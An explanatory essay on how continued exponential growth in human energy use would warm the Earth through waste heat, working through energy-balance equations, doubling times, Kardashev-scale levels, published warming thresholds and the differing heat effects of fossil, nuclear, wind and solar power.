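# Exponential growth in energy use and the Earth's heat limit

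## Energy use, doubling and how the Earth loses heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. World energy use is now about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), while the planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. But energy use has been growing since the start of industrialisation. At a compound rate of 2% a year, it would be a thousand times larger in 350 years, and would produce more than a sixth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet would have to warm to radiate that extra heat, even if nobody burned any carbon in the meantime.

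*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) quotes a 1969 passage in which the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko expected human heat to be comparable with the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years, if energy use kept growing as it then did. That date now looks too early. One estimate from the time put world energy use at 4 terawatts, which would have to double about fifteen times to match the Sun's 120,000. Doing so within two centuries requires growth of more than 5% a year. Slower growth delays the date only by centuries. At 2% a year from today's level, the two flows would be equal in about 440 years, and at 1% in about 870.

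### How much energy people use

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. Statisticians usually report the energy used in a year, in exajoules (10¹⁸ joules) or terawatt-hours, and dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year converts this to an average power. They mostly count primary energy, which is energy as people take it from nature (fuel, sunlight, uranium), before any conversion losses.

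The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 655 exajoules in its *Global Energy Review 2026*. That is an average of 20.8 terawatts, or about 2,500 watts per person, roughly the power of an electric kettle running day and night. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, it comes to 0.041 watts per square metre. Climate scientists call this waste heat per square metre the anthropogenic heat flux. Balbi and Lingam calculate a flux of 0.04 watts per square metre from a figure of 180,000 terawatt-hours for 2022.

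The other standard source, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, gives a lower total for world supply in 2025, just above 600 exajoules, or 19 terawatts. The two agree closely on coal, oil and gas (about 520 exajoules in both), so the gap must lie in the other energy sources, probably mostly in how much firewood and other biomass each one counts. The total also depends on accounting rules. As Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, the Energy Institute counts the energy content of fuels, but for renewables it counts only the electricity generated. Until 2024 it credited wind and solar power with the fossil fuel that would have generated the same electricity. The newer rule is better for a study of heat because the old one included fuel that was never burned and so released no heat.

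The difference between 600 and 655 exajoules doesn't affect the argument much, because it is about an eighth of one doubling, or four to five years of growth at 2%.

### Doubling times

If power starts at P₀ and grows by a fraction a each year, then after t years it is

P = P₀(1 + a)ᵗ

Taking logarithms and assuming that a is small, Balbi and Lingam turn this round to give the time needed to reach any level:

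t ≈ (1/a) × ln(P/P₀)

For a doubling, P/P₀ is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.693, so the doubling time is about 69 divided by the growth rate in percent. People usually use 70, which is easier to divide and slightly more accurate for rates between 1% and 3%. The IEA reports growth of 2% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025, which correspond to doubling times of 35 and 54 years.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so energy use that starts at 20.8 terawatts would reach about 21,300 terawatts. Most of the increase comes at the end. The tenth doubling takes the same number of years as the first but adds more than 10,000 terawatts, compared with about 21. After nine doublings, energy use would be only half of the final total.

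Because the formula is logarithmic, small corrections also change the result little. Even if engineers could cut the heat from each unit of energy to a tenth, that would delay the limit by only 3.3 doublings, or about 115 years at 2% growth. Halving the growth rate would delay it far more, because it doubles every waiting time.

### Why used energy turns into heat

A coal-fired power station turns about a third of the heat in its fuel into electricity and releases the rest into a river or the air. Better engineering can reduce this loss but cannot eliminate it, because an engine that takes in heat at temperature T_H and rejects it at T_C can convert at most a fraction 1 − T_C/T_H into work, with both temperatures in kelvins. For steam at 800 kelvins and a river at 300, the limit is about 62%. Across the whole energy system, according to Evans and Nam, about two thirds of primary energy is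 wasted before it does anything useful.

The useful third eventually becomes heat too. Lamplight warms the walls that absorb it. A car's motion heats its brakes, its tyres and the air, and a computer immediately turns almost all its electricity into heat. However, a little energy stays in materials such as aluminium and plastics for a time, and a little escapes through the atmosphere as light.

For the planet, waste heat is therefore all the heat that used energy finally becomes, including heat from energy that did useful work first. Balbi and Lingam begin with a narrower definition, the energy lost in conversion, and then set waste heat roughly equal to total energy use because conversion losses are so large in practice. A stronger reason to treat them as equal is that the useful energy also ends as heat. An efficient machine gets more service out of each joule, but the joule still becomes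 heat, so efficiency reduces the heat only if people use fewer joules.

Some of this heat would have been produced anyway. Sunlight drives the wind, the rivers and the growth of plants, and their energy becomes heat whether or not people use it. Solar panels draw mostly on light that the Earth was already absorbing. According to the IEA, fossil fuels and nuclear power supplied 553 of the 655 exajoules in 2025, so the additional heat is closer to 17.5 terawatts.

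### How the Earth sheds heat

The Earth loses heat to space only by infrared radiation, because conduction and convection need matter to carry the heat and the Earth sits in a near-vacuum. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) points out that the Earth exchanges energy with space but practically no mass. Winds and currents can move heat from one place to another, and the deep ocean can store it for a while, but these processes don't remove it from the planet.

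A short calculation gives the planet's temperature. At the Earth's distance, the Sun delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces it squarely. The Earth intercepts a disc of this light, but its surface has four times the disc's area, so the average over the whole surface is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of this, a share called the albedo. Multiplying the remaining 238 watts per square metre by the Earth's area gives the 120,000 terawatts that the planet absorbs.

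Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a warm surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its absolute temperature and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A planet at a steady temperature must radiate as much power as it absorbs and generates, which is called energy balance. If the Earth's surface radiated straight to space, 238 watts per square metre would hold it at 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. It actually averages about 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, because the atmosphere absorbs much of the infrared from the ground and sends part of it back down.

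Balbi and Lingam put all of this into one equation:

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the incoming sunlight, A the albedo, Q the waste heat per square metre and τ the net share of the surface's radiation that escapes, which is about 0.61 at today's temperature. If Q rises while S, A and τ stay fixed, the surface temperature T rises until the outgoing radiation matches the larger heat supply. Because radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, 1% more heat raises the absolute temperature by about a quarter of a percent, or 0.7 °C, before any climate feedbacks strengthen or weaken the warming.

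The equation is a crude model that treats the Earth as a single point without poles, seasons or oceans. Balbi and Lingam offer it as a way to capture the main trend. They also leave out the heat from radioactive decay inside the planet, which is about 0.07 watts per square metre. Human energy use is already more than half of that.

### Direct heating and greenhouse warming

Burning coal warms the Earth in two ways. It releases heat, which adds to Q in the equation, and carbon dioxide, which lowers τ so that less of the surface's radiation escapes.

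Waste heat explains almost none of the global warming observed so far. Balbi and Lingam cite a radiative forcing (a change in the planet's energy balance that pushes its temperature up or down) of 2.7 watts per square metre from human greenhouse gases, more than sixty times the 0.04 from waste heat.

Direct heating depends on how much energy people are using now. If they stopped, they would add no more heat, and the planet would gradually radiate away what had built up. Carbon dioxide, however, accumulates in the atmosphere, and gas from a fire that went out decades ago still traps heat today. Most of the greenhouse warming would therefore last for centuries after emissions stopped.

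A society could replace fossil fuels with nuclear fusion and keep using as much energy. It would add no carbon dioxide, but all of that energy would still become heat. If energy use from such fuels doubled six times, the direct heating would roughly equal today's greenhouse forcing, and it would last as long as the energy use did.

### The Kardashev scale

Writers on the far future often measure energy use on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for the search for extraterrestrial civilisations. Kardashev defined a Type I civilisation as one that uses about as much power as humanity did at the time, 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation uses the output of a star like the Sun, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a Type III civilisation uses that of a galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year, according to *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026). At that rate, going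 from Type I to Type II would take about 3,200 years.

Steps of this size are too coarse to track any real society. The American astronomer Carl Sagan filled the gaps in 1973 with a continuous version:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10

where P is in watts. As *2060* (2022) recounts, Sagan rounded Types II and III to 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts and extended the same spacing downwards, which put Type I at 10¹⁶. The figure is thus a product of round numbers and corresponds to no physical property of the Earth. Sagan's own wording, which Ćirković quotes in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016), even describes it as power used "for interstellar communication", although later authors apply the formula to all energy use.

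The formula gives K = 0.73 for 20.8 terawatts. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) calculates the same rounded value from the Energy Institute's lower total. Each doubling of energy use adds 0.03 to K. Sagan rated humanity in 1973 as "something like Type 0.7", so energy use has roughly doubled in the half-century since. Type I is 10¹⁶ watts, which is 480 times today's use, or about nine doublings away. At 2% growth a year, reaching it would take a little over 300 years.

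Other authors define Type I differently. Wright and colleagues, in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), borrow a loose definition from the engineer Robert Zubrin, "full mastery of all its planet's resources", by which humanity is nearly Type I. Carrigan, in *Starry Messages* (2010), defines a Type I civilization as one that uses all the starlight that falls on its planet. Millis, in *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011), uses nearly the same words but gets about a tenth of the power, because he multiplies the area of the Earth's disc by 164 watts per square metre rather than the 1,360 that arrives above the atmosphere.

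| Definition of Type I | Power in watts | Doublings from 20.8 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Kardashev: humanity's energy use in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² | already passed |
| Sagan: ten powers of ten below Type II | 10¹⁶ | 8.9 |
| Millis: sunlight reaching the Earth | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 10.0 |
| Carrigan: all starlight falling on the planet | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 13.2 |

Humanity's position on the Kardashev scale also depends on how K is defined. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, reports published values from 0.55 to 0.76. Sagan's definition is the most widely used, so from here on Type I means 10¹⁶ watts. That much power released at the Earth's surface would come to about 20 watts per square metre, or 8% of the sunlight the planet absorbs.

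## How many doublings lead to dangerous warming

The energy-balance equation can turn any level of energy use into a temperature. Without waste heat, and with F for the absorbed sunlight (238 watts per square metre) and T₀ for the present surface temperature (288 kelvins), it becomes

F = τσT₀⁴

Waste heat Q adds to the left-hand side, and the surface has to settle at a higher temperature T:

F + Q = τσT⁴

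Dividing the second line by the first removes τ and σ, and leaves a formula for the warming, ΔT = T − T₀:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1

T₀ already reflects the greenhouse effect, but the formula assumes that the atmosphere lets through the same share of the surface's radiation however warm the surface gets. In the real atmosphere that share would change, and the formula's error grows with the warming.

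For example, 3 K of warming raises the temperature from 288 to 291 kelvins. The fourth power of 291/288 is 1.042, so the waste heat has to equal 4.2% of the absorbed sunlight, or 10 watts per square metre. Over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is 5,100 terawatts, about 250 times today's energy use of 20.8 terawatts, or a little under eight doublings. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

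| Warming | Waste heat (W/m²) | Power (TW) | Doublings | Years at 1% | Years at 2% | Years at 3% | Kardashev level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 K (today) | 0.041 | 20.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1 K | 3.3 | 1,700 | 6.3 | 440 | 220 | 150 | 0.92 |
| 3 K | 10 | 5,100 | 7.9 | 550 | 280 | 190 | 0.97 |
| 7 K | 24 | 12,200 | 9.2 | 640 | 320 | 220 | 1.01 |
| 12 K | 42 | 21,500 | 10.0 | 700 | 350 | 230 | 1.03 |
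| 42 K | 172 | 88,000 | 12.0 | 840 | 420 | 280 | 1.09 |
| 85 K (water boils) | 432 | 220,000 | 13.4 | 930 | 470 | 310 | 1.13 |

At 2% growth, the first kelvin of warming takes about 220 years, and the next eleven take less than 130 in total. At 1 K, the planet would be warming by about 0.2 K a decade, roughly the pace of global warming in recent decades, and at 12 K by more than 2 K a decade. Sagan's Type I civilisation, which uses 10¹⁶ watts, falls between the 3 K and 7 K rows. If it released that much heat at the surface of an Earth-like planet, it would warm the planet by nearly 6 K.

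The table counts all of today's energy use as extra heat. Counting only the 17.5 terawatts from fossil and nuclear fuels would add a quarter of a doubling to every row, or about nine years at 2% growth. The table also assumes that future growth comes from these fuels or from fusion. Solar panels heat the planet much less per joule delivered.

### Where the danger starts

Authors who use this calculation have chosen limits across almost the whole range in the table. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, report that the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner set the limit at only 1 K of warming in 1975. They use two limits from a 2010 study of heat stress by Sherwood and Huber. People and other mammals keep their temperature steady by losing heat to the air, and sweating stops helping once the air is hot and humid enough. Heat stress would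 exceed what mammals can tolerate in much of the tropics at about 7 K of global warming, and in most of the places where people live at about 12 K.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra's energy balance allows the albedo and the atmosphere's transparency to change with temperature, but they hold both constant when calculating dates. They find that warming of 7 K requires 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts and 12 K requires 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, which agrees with the table. At 2% growth, they estimate that energy use would reach the 12 K limit in 2370.

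*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) sets the limit at 3 K because climate scientists often treat that much warming as a tipping point. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) allows 7 K for greenhouse warming and direct heating combined. If greenhouse gases had already caused 3 K of that warming, direct heating would bring the total to 7 K after 8.4 doublings instead of 9.2, only about 30 years earlier at 2% growth.

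The most extreme threshold is the boiling point of water. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) is the latest work to use it, under the name "Kelvin Limit". The threshold is vivid, and few would dispute that it is too hot, but it offers little help in deciding how much energy a society can safely release.

The 12 K limit is based only on whether people can survive outdoors. Crops, ice sheets and coastlines would suffer well before warming reached that level. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 K. If heat from energy use is held to the same standard as carbon dioxide, the first two rows of the table are the relevant ones.

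### Feedbacks bring the limit closer

For small amounts of heat, the formula reduces to ΔT ≈ (T₀/4F) × Q, or 0.30 K for each watt per square metre. This assumes that nothing on the planet changes except its temperature. On the real Earth, warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and sea. Clouds also change, probably in a way that adds to the warming.

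Climate scientists measure the combined effect by estimating how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3 K and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, so the best estimate is roughly 0.8 K per watt per square metre. If a watt of released heat warms the planet as much as a watt of greenhouse forcing, feedbacks make the resulting warming about 2.6 times what it would be without them.

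The first rows of the table then change as follows:

| Warming | Doublings without feedbacks | Doublings with feedbacks | Years at 1%, with feedbacks | Years at 2%, with feedbacks | Years at 3%, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 6.3 | 4.9 | 340 | 170 | 120 |
| 3 K | 7.9 | 6.5 | 450 | 230 | 150 |

Feedbacks bring each limit 1.4 doublings closer, or about 50 years at 2% growth. Uncertainty in climate sensitivity matters less, since warming reaches 3 K after 6.2 to 6.8 doublings across the likely range. A single multiplier is unreliable for much larger warming because the feedbacks change as the planet heats up.

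Chaisson also mentions feedbacks but misjudges how they affect the timing. The paper calls its energy figures upper limits, which is right if feedbacks amplify the warming, but it calls the corresponding times lower limits. The times must also be upper limits, because growing energy use reaches a smaller amount sooner.

The ocean, by contrast, delays warming. It takes up heat slowly, so the surface is cooler at any moment than it will eventually become. In the same 2021 assessment, the best estimate of the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has just doubled is 1.8 K, which is 60% of the eventual 3 K. If the fraction were similar for growing waste heat, the planet would reach each temperature about 25 years later than the formula suggests at 2% growth. If energy use then stopped growing but did not fall, the rest of the warming would still occur.

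A reasonable estimate is therefore that dangerous warming takes between five and ten doublings. Five doublings cause about 1 K of warming if feedbacks act at full strength, and ten cause 12 K without feedbacks.

### Water vapour and the last rows of the table

The rows for 42 K and 85 K need more correction than this, because the Earth probably could not stay at the temperatures they describe. As a wet planet warms, its air fills with water vapour, which increasingly blocks infrared from the surface. Eventually the outgoing radiation stops increasing with temperature. If the planet absorbs more than this maximum, it has no steady temperature with liquid water on the surface and keeps heating until the oceans have evaporated, a process called the runaway greenhouse. *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018), following earlier work, defines the process as complete when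 the surface reaches about 647 kelvins, the critical point of water, above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct.

A milder state, the moist greenhouse, usually comes first. The oceans remain, but so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that sunlight splits it, the hydrogen escapes to space, and the planet dries out over geological time. The 42 K row corresponds to a surface temperature of 330 kelvins, close to the point at which a moist greenhouse begins in simple models.

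Planetary scientists have studied these thresholds because they mark the inner edge of the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet can keep liquid water. They express the thresholds as increases in sunlight. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, apply the results to waste heat by assuming that each watt affects the climate like a watt of absorbed sunlight. They cite climate models in which the runaway starts at 10% more sunlight and others in which the Earth survives 21% more, and attribute the disagreement mostly to clouds. *Habitable Zones of Post-Main Sequence Stars* (2016) uses about 11%, from three-dimensional models. *Inner Edge of Habitable Zones for Earth-sized Planets* (2019) finds a threshold near 30% for planets mostly covered by water.

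One well-known estimate is far lower. *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars* (Kopparapu et al., 2013) puts the moist greenhouse limit at 0.99 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where sunlight is only 2% stronger. Its model treats the atmosphere as a single column of air saturated with water. On a real planet, winds create dry regions, such as the air over the great deserts, where heat escapes more easily. The three-dimensional models include these winds, so their thresholds are more trustworthy.

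In doublings from today's energy use, the thresholds are as follows.

| Extra absorbed heat | Waste heat (W/m²) | Doublings | Warming from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 K |
| 10% | 24 | 9.2 | 7 K |
| 21% | 50 | 10.3 | 14 K |
| 30% | 71 | 10.8 | 20 K |

The simple formula thus gives a seemingly bearable warming of 7 to 20 K at points where the three-dimensional models no longer have a steady climate. The warming that leads to boiling starts after 9 to 11 doublings, so the 13.4 in the main table is too high by at least two and a half. At 12,000 terawatts, the 10% threshold, all of the human heat would still need about 9,000 years to evaporate the oceans. People would reach the heat-stress limits long before that.

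### Why the date hardly moves

The time needed to reach the limit is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the limit to the starting power, so an error by a factor k in either one shifts the date by ln(k)/a, where a is the growth rate. The shift is the same whether the limit is 200 or 900 years away.

Thomas Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, has made such calculations from different starting points. A 2011 post on Murphy's blog, Do the Math, starts from 12 terawatts, while Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022) gives current energy use as 18 terawatts. Both assume 2.3% annual growth, at which this 50% difference changes the result by 18 years in a calculation that spans four centuries.

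A large error in the threshold can also have little effect on the timing. Abbot and Malani get about 300 years at 2.3% growth whether they put the runaway greenhouse at 10% or at 21%. (Their equation gives 299 and 331.) They also point out that blocking all sunlight would only slightly delay boiling. Human heat would then have to supply 670 watts per square metre instead of 432, which takes 22 more years at 2% growth. Blocking all sunlight would have a much larger effect on the time to reach a 3 K limit. It would allow nearly 25 times as much waste heat and add 160 years, but plants would not survive.

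At 2% growth, a tenfold efficiency gain delays the limit by about 115 years, so engineers would have to repeat it that often to postpone the limit indefinitely. Many machines cannot achieve even one such gain. Murphy notes that electric motors are 80 to 90% efficient, and that light-emitting diodes are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light.

A modest fall in the growth rate achieves as much. Warming reaches 12 K after 350 years if energy use grows by 2% a year, after 470 years at 1.5%, and after 540 years at the 2025 rate of 1.3%. Abbot and Malani consider a world where population has stopped growing but income per person and energy productivity continue on their trends since 1965. Energy use then grows by 0.53% a year, and they estimate that a runaway greenhouse is 1,500 to 2,000 years away, but their equation gives 1,300 to 1,450 years.

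So the number of doublings is known fairly well, but the calendar date is uncertain, mostly because of economics and demography. Better climate physics would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

### From Budyko's forecast to Murphy's reductio

Budyko's 1969 threshold was the point where heat from human energy use becomes comparable with the energy from the Sun. By the formula above, if that heat equaled the sunlight Earth absorbs, the surface would warm by 54 K. Energy use would reach that level after 12.5 doublings. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* gives a similar figure of about 50 K and estimates that humanity will reach that level in around 400 years if energy use keeps doubling about every 30 years.

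Budyko extrapolated a trend, and Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Harvard who first published the 3 K estimate in 2008, did much the same. In the 2014 paper, energy use starts at 19 terawatts and grows by 2% a year, which leads to 3 K of warming in about 280 years and 10 K in about 350. In a second scenario, which Chaisson considers more realistic, population levels off at nine billion and rich countries increase their energy use by 1% a year. Poorer countries increase theirs by 5% a year until they catch up in the middle of the 22nd century, and then everyone grows at 1%. Warming reaches 3 K in 320 years, only 40 years later than in the first scenario, because the poorer countries' rapid growth makes up for much of the slower growth elsewhere. It reaches 10 K in 450 years.

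Chaisson thinks energy use will probably keep growing, and suggests that our species may need to use more energy per person to survive. This is the weakest part of the argument, because thermodynamics can predict the warming that growth would cause, but not whether growth will continue.

Murphy makes almost the same calculation for the opposite purpose. The 2011 Do the Math post assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, because that rate multiplies it by ten each century. This is somewhat lower than the 2.9% average for the United States since 1650. After about 1,400 years, people would be using as much power as the Sun emits. To radiate that power away from its far smaller surface, the Earth would have to be hotter than the Sun's surface, at roughly 60,000 kelvins. Murphy says from the start that the assumptions are "deeply flawed" and that this is the point.

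Murphy's 2022 article in *Nature Physics* sets out the equations. Murphy computes the temperature at which a planet without an atmosphere would balance sunlight and waste heat, then adds a fixed 33 K for the greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam let the greenhouse effect grow in proportion, which gives slightly faster warming. Boiling takes 517 watts of waste heat per square metre in Murphy's version and 432 in theirs, a difference of about eight years at 2.3% growth. The Earth reaches 373 K, the boiling point of water, just over 400 years after 2000.

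Murphy describes the extrapolation as "in no way meant to be taken as a prediction". It is a reductio ad absurdum that starts by assuming energy use can keep growing at its historical rate and ends with the impossible result of boiling oceans. Murphy expects growth to end much earlier, perhaps within decades, as fossil fuels run down and population stops rising, and says it is not plausible that waste heat will ever become a real concern. Murphy also finds that today's waste heat is roughly a tenth of the planet's present energy imbalance, which is about 1 watt per square metre.

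Murphy agrees that nobody would let energy use grow for another 400 years, so that objection doesn't refute him. His reductio shows that energy use on the Earth's surface cannot grow exponentially for very long. It doesn't show that the heat limit will be what stops the growth, and it doesn't cover energy used in space. Extending the conclusion from energy to the economy requires separate premises about prices and efficiency.

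The right threshold depends on the purpose. Boiling works well for showing that energy use can't keep growing exponentially, because a lenient limit makes the argument harder to dispute. Estimating how much energy people can safely use requires a stricter limit and has to include the feedbacks that Murphy could leave out.

The results are less scattered than they look. The last column below counts each threshold from today's 20.8 terawatts, assuming 2% growth and no feedbacks.

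| Author | Threshold | Published result | Years from now at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budyko (1969) | heat comparable with sunlight | less than 200 years | 440 |
| Chaisson (2014) | 3 K | 280 years at 2% | 280 |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) | 12 K | the year 2370 at 2% | 350 |
| Murphy (2022) | boiling | just over 400 years at 2.3% | 470 |
| Abbot and Malani (2025) | runaway greenhouse | about 300 years at 2.3% | 320 to 360 |
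| Balbi and Lingam (2025) | loss of habitable conditions | up to about 1,000 years at 1% | up to about 500 |

Budyko's date stands out because he assumed much faster growth. The other dates differ mainly because they are based on different limits for how hot the planet can become. All the estimates use nearly the same energy balance, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

### Testing Balbi and Lingam's results

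The main table uses Balbi and Lingam's energy balance, so we can use it to check their main conclusion. They find that an Earth-like planet would lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year. In the table, 1% annual growth from today leads to 12 K of warming in 700 years and boiling in 930. However, Balbi and Lingam count from the start of exponential growth. If energy use was then about a thousandth of a watt per square metre, roughly the level of 1800, 1% annual growth would take about 1,050 years to reach 12 K and 1,300 to reach boiling. With either starting point, their conclusion holds as an order of magnitude.

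Their check of the model against a climate simulation is less convincing. The simulation comes from Flanner's *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009), with a heat flux of 0.028 watts per square metre globally, 0.39 in the continental United States and 0.68 in western Europe. Balbi and Lingam put a regional flux into their formula and compare the result with the simulated warming. But the formula describes a planet that can lose heat only to space, while wind also carries heat from a region to its neighbours. The formula gives 0.2 K for western Europe's flux, which would be the warming if the entire Earth released heat at that rate, and less than 0.01 K for the global flux. A fair test would use the global flux in the formula and compare the result with the simulated change in global average temperature.

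Balbi and Lingam also calculate that a civilisation would make its planet uninhabitable above a level of 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale. This conflicts with their own energy balance. At 0.9, energy use is 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by 0.6 K. At 0.85, the warming is only 0.2 K.

The likely cause is a unit error. The ceiling depends on how much extra heat a planet could take before it left the habitable zone. A planet at the cold outer edge could take the most, an amount equal to the difference in sunlight between the two edges. Kopparapu and colleagues place the edges at 0.99 and 1.70 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where a planet would receive 1.02 and 0.35 times the Earth's sunlight, a difference of 0.67. *Habitable Zones of Post-Main Sequence Stars* describes more optimistic edges, based on evidence of past water on Mars and its absence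 on Venus, at 1.77 and 0.32 times the Earth's sunlight, a difference of 1.45. These figures are ratios because, as *Inside the Eirenesphere* (2026) explains, Kopparapu and colleagues normalise the flux to the solar value, so 1 stands for about 1,360 watts per square metre.

Multiplying 0.67 and 1.45 by the Earth's surface area, as if they were watts per square metre, gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ and 7.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, or Kardashev levels of 0.85 and 0.89. This is almost exactly the published range. Restoring the missing factor of 1,360 raises the levels to 1.17 and 1.20. A stricter calculation would also divide by four, because sunlight spreads over a sphere, and leave out the 30% that the planet reflects, giving a ceiling of 1.09 to 1.12. *A New Definition of Exoplanet Habitability* (2023) uses slightly different edges, 1.107 and 0.356, which lead to nearly the same values.

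The error also affects Balbi and Lingam's estimate that crossing the habitable zone takes under 1,000 years at 1% growth. At that rate, growth by a factor of 1,360 takes about 720 years. Recalculating from a starting value of a thousandth of a watt per square metre gives a corrected time of about 1,200 to 1,400 years.

These corrected figures are for a planet that starts at the outer edge, where extra heat would at first be beneficial. The Earth is near the inner edge and can take much less extra heat. If the runaway greenhouse starts at 10 to 21% more heat, the Earth's ceiling is K = 1.01 to 1.04. Limiting warming to 3°C lowers the ceiling to 0.97, or about 0.93 with feedbacks.

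## Why energy from sunlight heats the planet less

The limits in the previous section assume that fuels or fusion supply the growth in energy use. Wind turbines and solar panels avoid these limits only in part, even though they draw on energy that is already passing through the climate. Wind power adds almost no heat, but the atmosphere can supply only a few doublings of energy use. Sunlight could supply far more, but solar panels are darker than most of the ground they cover, so they add heat by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

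### Which sources add heat

Whether a source heats the planet depends on what would have happened to its energy if nobody had used it. Coal would have stayed underground, and uranium would have kept most of its energy for hundreds of millions of years. All the heat they release is therefore added to what the climate would otherwise receive, and so is the heat from fusion. A geothermal well mostly brings up heat that would have stayed in the rock for thousands of years, so nearly all of that heat is added too.

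Friction turns the wind's energy into heat within days, with or without a turbine. A turbine only changes where that heat is released, such as in a city instead of a field. Similarly, a river's water warms by about a quarter of a degree when it falls 100 metres, and a hydroelectric plant releases that heat where the electricity is used instead. Cowern and Ahn (2008), in *Thermal emissions and climate change*, classify energy sources on this basis and group waves and tides with wind.

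Biomass is harder to classify. Mullan and Haqq-Misra group it with fossil and nuclear fuels. This seems too strict for wood and crops that grow back, since the plants would have released the same heat as they rotted.

Ocean thermal plants run an engine on the temperature difference between warm surface water and the cold water far below, at an efficiency of about 6%. By Cowern and Ahn's equation, generating one joule of electricity moves a net 16 joules of heat from the surface to the deep ocean, after accounting for the heat the electricity turns into. Cowern and Ahn count this as cooling, but the heat stays on the planet. Because a cooler surface radiates less to space, the Earth as a whole would gain heat until the deep water came back up.

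| Source | Share of its energy that is added heat |
|---|---|
| Coal, oil, gas, fission, fusion | all |
| Geothermal | nearly all |
| Wind, rivers, waves, tides | almost none |
| Biomass that grows back | almost none |
| Solar panels on the ground | only the light that the ground would have reflected |
| Sunlight redirected from space | all that would have missed the Earth |

### The heat that solar panels add

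Suppose sunlight of intensity I falls on a piece of ground with albedo A. The ground absorbs (1 − A)I. If a panel with albedo Aₚ covers it, the panel absorbs (1 − Aₚ)I. All of this becomes heat in the end, including the part that first travels down a wire as electricity, so the added heat is the difference between the two:

(1 − Aₚ)I − (1 − A)I = (A − Aₚ)I

Dividing by the power the panel collects, (1 − Aₚ)I, gives the formula that both Balbi and Lingam and Mullan and Haqq-Misra use:

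added heat = (A − Aₚ)/(1 − Aₚ) × power collected

For a perfectly black panel and the planet's average albedo of 0.3, the ratio is 0.3, because the other 70% of the collected sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A society running on black panels could therefore collect 3.3 times as much power before the planet reached a given temperature. That is 1.7 doublings, which take about 60 years at 2% growth. Mullan and Haqq-Misra get the same delay. They calculate that 12 K of warming would take 6.9 × 10¹⁶ watts from black panels covering 40% of the planet, and would come in 2430 rather than 2370.

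Real panels reflect some sunlight, and a panel that reflected as much as the ground beneath it would add no heat. *A high-resolution prediction dataset for solar energy across China (2015-2060)* (2025) assumes a panel albedo of 0.1, which lowers the ratio to 0.22 and raises the gain to 2.2 doublings.

Cowern and Ahn propose solar panels that reflect more sunlight than the ground. A solar cell can't use infrared light whose photons carry too little energy to free an electron, and in most panels that light becomes heat. A mirror behind the cell could reflect most of it back to the sky. In their idealised model, such panels generally reflect more than the land they replace and so cool the planet slightly. The model assumes that the cell wastes no usable photons and that the mirror reflects 90% of the rest. Cowern and Ahn call the idea speculative.

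### Why the site matters

The heat a solar farm adds depends on the albedo of the ground or water it covers, rather than the planet's average albedo. Clouds do most of the planet's reflecting, and panels beneath them can't absorb the light they send back to space. Cowern and Ahn give an albedo of 0.25 to 0.45 for flat, hot desert. Dense forest has an albedo of about 0.1, according to *Photovoltaic drives 100× carbon reduction and albedo-driven cooling exceeding forestation* (Yuan, Zhao and Guo, 2025), and open ocean about 0.06. A panel with an albedo of 0.1 would therefore add a lot of heat in the Sahara and none in a forest, and would slightly reduce the heat absorbed at sea.

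This is awkward for planners, because deserts have the most sunshine and the fewest competing uses for the land.

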